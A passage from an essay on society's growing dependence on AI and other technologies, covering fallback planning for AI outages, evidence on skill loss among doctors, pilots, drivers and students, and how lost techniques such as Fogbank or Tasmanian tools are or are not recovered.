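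There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value they placed on waiting to learn more was over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. Both results are of little use for estimating the option value for hospital records, which would depend on how soon faults appear.

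### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

The hospital saves 160 only if the old system works when the staff turn to it. In July 2026, the Oxford computer scientist Shelby published *The AI Resilience Gap*, a framework for British financial firms that is largely about making sure a fallback would work when needed. Financial regulators already require these firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable, and show that they could stay within that limit. Shelby thinks firms often check that an AI system is accurate and fair without asking what would happen if they lost it. A bank's model could pass every such check even if the bank couldn't operate without it.

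Shelby sorts dependencies into three classes. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for example by hand. It is irreducible if the firm could do neither. Combining these classes with the importance of the service gives four tiers:

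- **Tier 1** covers important services with no fallback. The firm should plan how it would leave the provider, make sure its board knows about the risk, and try to create a substitute.
- **Tier 2** covers important services that have a substitute or a reduced way of working. The firm should practise using it.
- **Tier 3** covers minor uses with no fallback. The firm should check that important services don't gradually come to rely on them.
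- **Tier 4** covers minor uses that are easy to replace, for which ordinary monitoring is enough.

A firm can't move a service out of Tier 1 just by writing a fallback into its plans. Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but Shelby accepts this only if the firm has enough staff, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it decay, the fallback is "fictional" and the service belongs in Tier 1.

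One of Shelby's examples is a bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions and keeps a call centre in case it fails. Such a fallback can become inadequate as the bank cuts staff. In an illustration with invented numbers, each employee can answer 40 questions a day, so the bank needs 250 people to answer 10,000. The assistant takes over 8,000 of the questions, and the bank cuts the call centre to 50 people, who can answer the other 2,000. The bank's plans still list the call centre as the fallback, but on the day the assistant stops, four in five questions will go unanswered.

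The bank doesn't have to pay 200 people to stay on call. If only a fifth of the questions are urgent, such as those about stolen cards, the remaining 50 employees can deal with them while other customers wait. This works only if the bank has decided beforehand which questions are urgent and practised sorting them.

Shelby also describes failures that are hard to notice. A bank's credit model may start to misjudge applicants when the bank expands into a new group of customers. It still scores every application on time, so nobody sees a reason to use the fallback. Shelby wants firms to test such systems against cases with known answers, and to decide in advance how inaccurate a system must become before they treat it as broken. But he concedes that this is much harder when an outside company runs the model and can change it without notice.

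Where no fallback is possible, Shelby recommends planning an exit and designing software so that the firm can switch providers. The software could, for example, use a single connection that works with several companies' models. The replacement doesn't have to be the old method, so a bank that could never go back to paper may still have a way out.

But a way out for one bank may not work for all of them. If a major provider fails and every bank turns to the same rival at once, the rival may not have enough computers to serve them all. Shelby acknowledges that a single firm can't see how many others share its dependence, and leaves that problem to regulators. His tiers rest on judgement, and his examples are illustrations, not records of real outages. They explain what a good fallback needs, but not how much the framework would improve one.

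### The American promise of a human alternative

While Shelby's firms are protecting their own services, the Biden administration's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) focused on the people affected by automated systems. It said that they should be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and to reach a person if the system failed or made a mistake. It also said that organisations should staff this human fallback, test it with people who have trouble using the automated system, and maintain it for as long as that system is in use. In urgent cases the fallback should be available at once. For example, a building manager should be able to open the door when the card reader fails.

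In some of the Blueprint's examples, there was no such manager. Colorado required people claiming unemployment benefit to verify their identity with a smartphone, and many went without the benefit because no human alternative was readily available. In another case, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she was refused pain relief. She managed to find out what had gone wrong, but the doctors were afraid to override the system.

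The second case adds something to Shelby's test, because the hospital's qualified doctors on duty presumably still knew how to prescribe painkillers but didn't feel free to use their judgement. The Blueprint's answer was that when a human reviewer overrules a system, the organisation should make sure the new decision takes effect everywhere and reverse any harm the old one did.

Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace how the Blueprint influenced rules for federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The Biden version of those rules required agencies to let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions and appeal harmful ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The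 Blueprint was a separate document, but The Conference Board judged it "likely no longer operative" in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*.

OMB replaced its rules in April 2025. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, noted that the new rules kept human oversight and appeals but no longer required agencies to tell people expressly when an AI system had decided against them. That weakens the appeals process, because someone who doesn't know that software rejected her application has less reason to ask a person to review it. OMB also told agencies to have a plan for discontinuing important AI systems that perform badly. Collingridge would have approved of this, but an agency that can switch off a system still needs another way to process applications.

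### Billions of people cannot return to foraging

If a dependence were acceptable only while people could reverse it, farming would be unacceptable. The world probably had a few million people before farming, and it now has more than eight billion. Even if foraging could support ten times as many people as it did then, about 99 in every 100 would starve if everyone returned to it. Rousseau, who blamed iron and corn for the ruin of humanity, accepted that people like himself could no longer live on grass and acorns. If farming was acceptable, a dependence can be acceptable even when nobody can undo it.

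Defenders of the view can reply that a way out of a dependence can be a switch to another method or supplier, as well as a return to what people did before. Roughly half the world's people eat food grown with nitrogen fertiliser made in factories, and farmers couldn't replace it all with manure. But many countries make this fertiliser, mostly from natural gas, and factories can also make it from coal or from hydrogen produced with electricity. Converting the factories would take years and raise the price of food, but people could stop making fertiliser from gas, or stop buying it from a particular country, while still using it.

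This reply can justify too many dependencies. People who can choose between makes of car still depend on cars, which is what Illich called a radical monopoly. Almost every dependence passes the test if any rival product counts as a way out, but almost every important one fails if people must be able to return to their earlier way of life. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, found a similar vagueness in environmental law, since any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way.

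It helps to specify what people might want to change, and then ask how hard it would be to change. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the effects would fade on their own and how much people could deliberately undo them. On that reading, farming did close off foraging for most of humanity, which was a real loss, but the billions of people farming feeds could reasonably think it was worth it. The view then becomes less simple, because people have to weigh the difficulty of going back against the technology's benefits instead of rejecting the technology outright.

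### What fallbacks cost

Danaher thought that preparing for rare breakdowns might waste effort. In a health service, it might also mean saving fewer lives. Suppose a standby system for sending out ambulances costs £1 million a year. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the main system will fail, in which case the standby would save 60 lives, so it would save an average of 0.6 lives a year. If spending the same £1 million on treatment would save two lives a year, the money is better spent on treatment unless the main system fails more than once every 30 years on average.

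A cheaper fallback might do better. If paper maps, radios and an annual drill cost £100,000 a year and would save 40 of the 60 lives, they save 0.4 lives a year on average, compared with 0.2 if the service spent that money on treatment. The service could also keep the full standby for the first year or two, when it is likely to learn most about the new system, and then decide again. Some fallbacks will still be too expensive at any plausible risk of failure. A health service that keeps them anyway should be able to explain why preventing a rare disaster matters more to it than saving a larger number of patients one at a time.

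Waiting can also do harm. Croy pointed out that when a problem is urgent, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, people may reasonably choose a faster and less flexible path. The harm from delay can be irreversible, as when a patient dies while a hospital tests a new treatment. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more irreversible warming.

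### A way back that people can use

No law stops the woman in the car town from walking to work, but it is much too far. A way back can also be much harder for some people than for others. Her manager may be able to afford a flat beside the business park even though the office cleaner can't. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people any influence over it.

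An alternative also tends to decay when nobody uses it. If the town keeps three buses in a garage for emergencies, their batteries may go flat and the drivers will find other jobs. Running one route every day, at a loss, keeps drivers, a timetable and regular passengers who report late buses. People can easily mistake the subsidy for waste, because on most days nearly everyone in town drives.

Even a good way back helps only people who can tell when to take it. The woman who follows her assistant's advice on every moral question could stop tomorrow, so her dependence looks easy to reverse. But if the advice gradually got worse, she might be slow to notice, because she has had so little practice at judging it. Someone who cares only about keeping a way back therefore has a reason to agree with Ferdman about reasoning and judgement, though not about friendship or creativity. People need reasoning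 to recognise a mistake, whether or not it is also part of a good life.

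## Whether unused skills fade and whether people regain them

A bank that plans for its staff to take over if its software fails is relying on skills they may hardly use for years. The safety of this plan depends on how quickly those skills fade and how much practice people need to regain them.

Suppose the navigation devices of Anna, Ben and Carla fail, and each takes two hours to make a 40-minute trip with an atlas. Anna used to read maps well but has forgotten how, so she needs a refresher course. Ben never learned and needs lessons from the beginning. Carla can still read maps, but she misses several turnings because she has got used to waiting for instructions. She needs only a few days to become as quick as she ever was. Anyone who timed just the first trip would think all three had the same problem, and much of the research on skill loss measures only the first attempt.

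### Doctors without their AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from four clinics in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before the installation and the three months after.

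Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this fall of 6 percentage points, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The two periods also involved different patients. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

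On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is below the rate before the system arrived, although that difference could be chance. This is puzzling because a review of 20 randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overestimated the benefit, because doctors in those trials had also become worse at working without AI.

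Even if the fall is real, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and they had 27 years' experience on average. The researchers' explanation is that people who get used to such help become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. That would make the doctors more like Carla than Anna, and they might have recovered within weeks if the system had gone for good. The study ended with the AI still in use, so it can't show whether they would have.

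In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who no longer have to scan every frame for growths may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. In a reply printed beside the letter, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

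Journalists have been less careful. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) says the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". There is also evidence on the other side: *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in a specialist journal, calls research by Okumura and colleagues on similar software a "reassuring signal".

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which works out which way the pilot should steer) switched off. The pilots could still read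 the instruments and handle the controls well, with only some rustiness.

The 16 pilots had more trouble with tasks that required them to think ahead. None had recently practised navigating with the older radio equipment, though all had trained on it. Nearly all could still operate it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

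The researchers also blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so every airspeed indicator in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until they set off the warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Eight pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they had to infer that the skills had declined. That inference is plausible for navigation, because all 16 pilots remembered thorough training. But three pilots did not report much early training in recognising faulty instruments, and they may have been more like Ben.

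An older experiment included the missing baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots' physical skills survived surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing calculations and picturing the aircraft's position.

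Physical skills may fade more than this suggests. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand, and concluded in *Flying the Needles* (2016) that automation erodes fine control. The findings may differ partly in degree, since a large sample can reveal a loss of precision that would look like rustiness among 16 pilots.

Some pilots did worse than others in the Boeing simulator. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had long ago stopped following the flight while the computer navigated, and so lost the habit of doing it themselves. But the researchers measured wandering and errors in the same session, so inattention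 on the day could also explain the link.

A study published in 2018 by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, gives a clearer example of forgetting. It examined accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. The system used no AI, and the accountants, unlike the Polish doctors, had gone years without doing these tasks themselves.

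### Drivers and satellite navigation

The evidence on satellite navigation is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes. In one maze, 12 paths led from a central platform into a landscape of mountains and pyramids. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then rearranged the pairs. Someone who had learned where the objects lay relative to the landmarks could still find them, but someone who had memorised "go left when I see the pyramids" went wrong.

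Drivers who had used GPS for more hours over their lives did worse on five of 11 measures, including drawing a map and noticing landmarks. The correlations were between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the differences between drivers on those measures. The researchers used one-tailed confidence intervals, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant.

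Such correlations could arise because people who let a device guide them stop exercising their own ability, or because people who easily get lost buy the device. Dahmani and Bohbot argued against the second explanation because the heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower. But those ratings did not reliably reflect ability. In one maze, they had no significant relation to performance. In the other, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the researchers rearranged the paths.

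Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with a correlation of −0.68 for one maze test. This is better evidence of loss because the researchers could compare each driver's results over time. But with so few people, the confidence interval ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the relationship could be very strong or very weak. *How is GPS used?* lists several other studies that link dependence on GPS with a poorer sense of direction or more anxiety about getting lost, but these correlations can't show which came first.

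Other experiments show more directly that people who follow GPS learn less about a route than people who travel it with a map. They have failed to learn the route rather than lost a skill, and may still be perfectly able to learn the next one.

### Learning with a tool

The most careful experiments on AI concern beginners. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students did practice problems, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their books and notes alone, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of that chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed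 to give hints without revealing the answer.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on the exam, with about 27 marks out of 100 compared with 32. Students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same on the exam as those without AI. Students most often asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?", and it gave a correct one only about half the time. But Bastani and colleagues found that its mistakes explained little of the harm, and concluded that students had used it as a crutch. The students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less.

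These students had missed some of the practice from which the others learned. They probably hadn't lost a skill, since even the students without AI got only a third of the marks. Their result is also hard to explain as the shock of losing a tool, because the students with the tutor lost their chatbot just before the exam too, and did about as well as those who had never had one. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students who had missed practice caught up the following week.

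A randomised trial by Anthropic produced a similar result with adults. According to Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with instructions and web access, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code.

Help from a machine doesn't always have this effect. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to study algebra or statistics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups did not differ significantly from each other.

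Only one of these experiments, an older one using a puzzle, followed learners for months. In *The Over-Assisting Interface*, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf asked 30 people to move blue and yellow balls between boxes nine times under a set of rules. For half of them, the software greyed out illegal moves, as a word processor greys out "paste" when there is nothing to paste. The others got an error message when they tried an illegal move. Everyone learned to solve the puzzle, and the two groups were about equally fast. But when the researchers asked about the puzzle's central rule, everyone who had worked without the greying-out knew it, while only 60 per cent of the others did.

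Eight months later, 14 of the 30 came back and did the puzzle without greying-out. Those who had originally learned without it took about seven minutes to reach their first solution, and the others took about 13. This difference is significant only on a one-tailed test. After the first solution, the two groups did equally well. On a similar puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, those who had learned without help found an average of 4.1 solutions, against 1.4 for the others. *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?*, another paper on the same experiment, describes it as a pilot study and suggests that people who learn with too much help can soon catch up on a familiar task, but may still struggle to apply what they know to a new one.

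### Skills and basic abilities

Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), argue that the damage from relying on AI may be limited. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic cognitive abilities, such as paying attention or holding several things in mind at once. People need practice to acquire skills and to keep them, so handing the work to AI will probably weaken them. Basic abilities seem much harder to change. Decades of research on brain training have found that people get better at the exercises they practise without becoming generally sharper. If training barely improves these abilities, letting AI do some tasks may not harm them much.

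That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because an ability can be hard to improve and still easy to damage. Most people can't train their hearing to be better than normal, for example, but many lose some of it to loud music. Cash and colleagues note that schooling is associated with modest improvements in basic abilities, and leave open whether relying on AI for many years, or from early childhood, could have the opposite effect.

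Their argument is less reassuring about the core capacities Ferdman wants to protect, such as practical wisdom, because these are not basic abilities in this sense. A woman who lets an assistant make all her decisions may keep her working memory but be out of practice at weighing one job against another. If judgement depends on practice as much as Ferdman says, it is one of the skills that Cash and colleagues expect to decay.

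Knowledge may suffer in the same way. In one experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, people researched a topic with either Google or an AI system and then wrote advice for a friend without help. The AI users spent less time learning, learned less, and wrote shorter, less useful advice. Cash and colleagues think this happened because Google users had to open pages and combine what they found, whereas the AI did that for its users.

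### The abacus and the calculator

In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?*, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, offers a way to predict which tools will have such effects by distinguishing complementary from competitive tools for thinking. His main example of a complementary tool is the abacus, a frame of beads on which each column stands for units, tens, hundreds and so on. To add 27 and 15, a beginner adds five beads to the seven in the units column, exchanges ten of them for one bead in the tens column, and adds another bead there for the ten in 15. After enough practice, she can picture the beads and do the sum without the abacus.

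A calculator gives the answer, but its user only presses keys and doesn't see the steps. Krakauer calls calculators and GPS competitive tools because people who lose them are "no better than when we started". He also makes a separate claim, that competitive tools may weaken abilities people already have. An accountant who could multiply large numbers may get worse at it by using a calculator, but a person who never could loses nothing.

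The distinction between complementary and competitive tools fits the Turkish experiment only partly. Both chatbots ran on the same AI model, so their effects differed because of how the researchers had set them up. The ordinary chatbot was competitive. The tutor did no harm, but it didn't leave students more able than books and notes did, which a complementary tool should do. ChatGPT's hints did leave people more able than studying without hints. Classifying AI in general as complementary or competitive would therefore have predicted little. Even an abacus is complementary only for people who keep practising, since a beginner who loses hers after a week is about as able as when she started.

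Cockpit automation is equally hard to classify. The pilots had kept most of their skill at the controls but lost some of their skill at navigation, and those who kept their minds on the flight did better. It might be more useful to ask which steps people still carry out themselves when they use a tool. An abacus user moves every bead. Someone playing the version of the puzzle that greys out illegal moves never has to check whether a move is legal, and many of those players failed to learn the rule about legal moves. This distinction explains the results for learners quite well, but it doesn't explain the Polish doctors, who still did every step themselves on days without AI and seem to have got worse anyway.

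### Getting a skill back

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and memorised them again. After a day, relearning took him about a third less time than the original learning, and after a month about a fifth less. Even when he could recite almost nothing, he had retained some of what he learned. But he tested only himself, and memorising syllables is very different from a practical skill such as landing an aircraft.

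There is less evidence about how to restore skills that automation weakens. Casner recommends practice in flight or on simulators, but pilots who sometimes practised dealing with odd instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers thought this training might have covered only a few familiar faults. Cash and colleagues list refresher training among the open questions, including how often people would need it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

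A better study would include both experienced people and beginners, and would test everyone without the tool at the start. Researchers would then randomly assign people to work with or without the tool for a year, take it away, and test everyone for several months, with no teaching in the first few weeks and a refresher course after that. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* describes one part of such a design, an experiment that trained 38 complete beginners on a simulated flying task to measure how they gained and lost the skill.

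Suppose the experienced people score 80 out of 100 at the start. A year later, those who worked without the tool still score 80, while those who used it score 60 on the day they lose it. If they return to 80 after ten cases with no teaching, they are like Carla. If they stay near 60 until the refresher course, they are like Anna, and the researchers can measure how much skill they had left by comparing the hours they need now with the hours they needed originally. Beginners might start at 20 and reach 70 after a year without the tool but only 30 after a year with it. If those who used the tool then need nearly as much teaching as any other beginner, they are like Ben.

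Two precautions would make the results easier to interpret. Each test gives participants some practice, so the researchers should test some people only at the end. They could also pay some participants for accuracy. If payment alone brought a doctor's detection rate back up, the rate had fallen because she was making less effort, not because she had lost skill.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another. This design gets more information from a small number of doctors, but those who start with AI may carry its effects into the period without it. Researchers would need to know how quickly the skill comes back before they could decide how long a gap to leave between the periods.

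## Whether a society can recover a technique it has stopped practising

Anna has forgotten how to read a map and Ben never learned, but both can take lessons as long as someone can teach them. If every driver had relied on satellite navigation for two generations, there might be no teachers left. Anyone who wanted to learn would have to start from old atlases and whatever people had written about using them.

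### What written instructions leave out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), called it largely wrong to say, as people often do, that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it, and they don't teach their children with a list of instructions.

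Textbooks of nuclear physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that the tacit knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons might vanish if nobody designed or built them for about two generations. Engineers could still recreate it, as some archaeologists believe they have recreated Stone Age ways of chipping flint. But they would have to reinvent the skill instead of copying it, which might take as long as it did the first time, and they couldn't be sure it was the same skill.

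Some evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of it, with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain took longer still and built a significantly different design, even though several British scientists had worked on the original.

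These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The British case also fits their argument poorly, because British scientists had helped to build the bomb and should already have had some of the tacit knowledge. Perhaps each scientist knew only part of the work. Both countries did succeed, so the history is better evidence that copying is slow than that it is impossible.

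MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace their judgement. They had an interest in saying so, but they also knew the work better than anyone. MacKenzie concedes that people starting again would have some advantages over the first inventors. They would know roughly how hard the task was, and they could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power.

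### Fogbank

The United States has already had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, was planning to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead, and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old production facilities.

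The agency saw the danger and planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and work at the pilot plant stopped for a time when the money went to other weapons. The agency also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to meet the deadline, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

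GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, a little over 2 per cent of what the agency then expected to spend on refurbishing the W76. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute, and $24 million on keeping a separate assembly plant on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

Historians and campaigners disagree about how much knowledge the agency had lost. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied forgetting the recipe, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made it harder to restart production. It said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center, which campaigns for arms reduction, blamed bad management instead of a lack of expertise. GAO's account supports both explanations. The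 agency had to relearn the process, but the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead.

Part of the problem may also have been something no one had ever known. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the original Fogbank contained an important impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed from the ingredients. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, which draws on an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's journal, also points to an impurity. If the original workers didn't know that it mattered, even complete notes would not have mentioned it, and a retired worker might not have been able to help. Once the new team understood the impurity, they could control the material's quality better than their predecessors had.

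Something similar happened with Damascus steel, the patterned metal of old Middle Eastern swords, which smiths had stopped making by about 1900. In the 1990s the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray reproduced it and concluded that the pattern depended on traces of elements such as vanadium in the ore. A smith who followed the old method exactly but used ore from a different mine could have failed without knowing why.

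### Tasmania and the number of learners

The United States had money, surviving samples and a pilot plant. A small, isolated society has far fewer resources for recovering a technique. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) argues that such a society can lose a useful technique simply because too few people are learning it.

His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had most of the same tools and hundreds more. Some tools that Tasmanians had once used were gone. At one site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and 15 for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools vanished from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had vanished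 slightly earlier, and early visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, because they misunderstand something or make mistakes, but a few do better by luck or experiment. The next learners copy the best of them. The average change in skill in each round is

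−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here, a measures how far a typical copy falls short, b measures how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. The natural logarithm, ln N, appears because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptionally good copy, though each doubling of the group adds only the same fixed amount. Skill holds steady or improves if N is at least

exp(a/b − 0.577)

If a is seven times b, the group needs about 616 learners. If the skill is slightly harder to copy, so that a is eight times b, the group needs about 1,674. Henrich used an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact to calculate that there were 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. That would be enough to keep the first skill but not the second, which fits his observation that some stone tools improved while more complex equipment disappeared.

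The fit is less impressive than it looks, because nobody had measured a or b for any of these tools. Henrich hoped that experiments would provide those measurements. Until they do, someone can explain the loss or survival of any tool by assuming whatever difficulty of copying fits the outcome.

Archaeologists have also questioned whether the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre might protect people from the cold better than clothing, and Allen thought it made sense to give up fish where seals and seabirds were plentiful. Bassett proposed that the Tasmanians may never have fished, and that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, and that his model doesn't depend on fishing. He also pointed to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where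 people in a similar or harsher climate fished, made bone tools, sewed skins into clothes, and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This answers the argument about climate well, but one comparison can't show that population made the difference.

The theoretical criticism is that a larger population helps only if learners can recognise the best practitioner and get close enough to copy them. If everyone learned from one person chosen at random, average skill would decline by the same amount in a village as in a city. Henrich showed that his threshold stays the same if people learn partly from their parents, but his equation assumes that learning from parents involves no loss on average, which is optimistic for a difficult craft. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that models of this kind link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that the archaeological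 evidence often contradicts them. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, however, found in 2010 that Pacific island societies with more people had more complex fishing tools.

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the loss can be reversed in his model. The skill for which a is eight times b declines by about 0.52b per generation with 1,000 learners, but improves by about 0.87b with 4,000. If an island lost contact with its neighbours for 20 generations and then regained it, the larger group would recover the lost skill in about 12. This assumes that someone still practises a crude version of the skill. If no one does, people have to import it or reinvent it, and the Tasmanians had no neighbours to learn from.

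Modern professions can be much smaller than Henrich's groups. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted only a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers in the United States. By Henrich's formula, 40 learners could maintain a skill only if a were less than about 4.3 times b. Small professions can survive because they have textbooks, drawings and formal training, which make copying more accurate and so reduce a.

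### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, offer a much more alarming model in *The enrichment paradox*. They argue that when AI becomes good enough, people will suddenly stop practising their skills and find it almost impossible to get them back. The title comes from an ecological theory in which giving prey more food can destabilise the populations of both prey and predators.

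Two equations describe how human capability, H, and delegation to AI, D, change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H runs from zero (no skill) to one (full skill), and D is the share of tasks that people hand over. In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. They forget at a rate set by β as they delegate more. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn even if they have no skill left. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own. They also copy one another, so delegation grows faster when the average rate, D̄, is high. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

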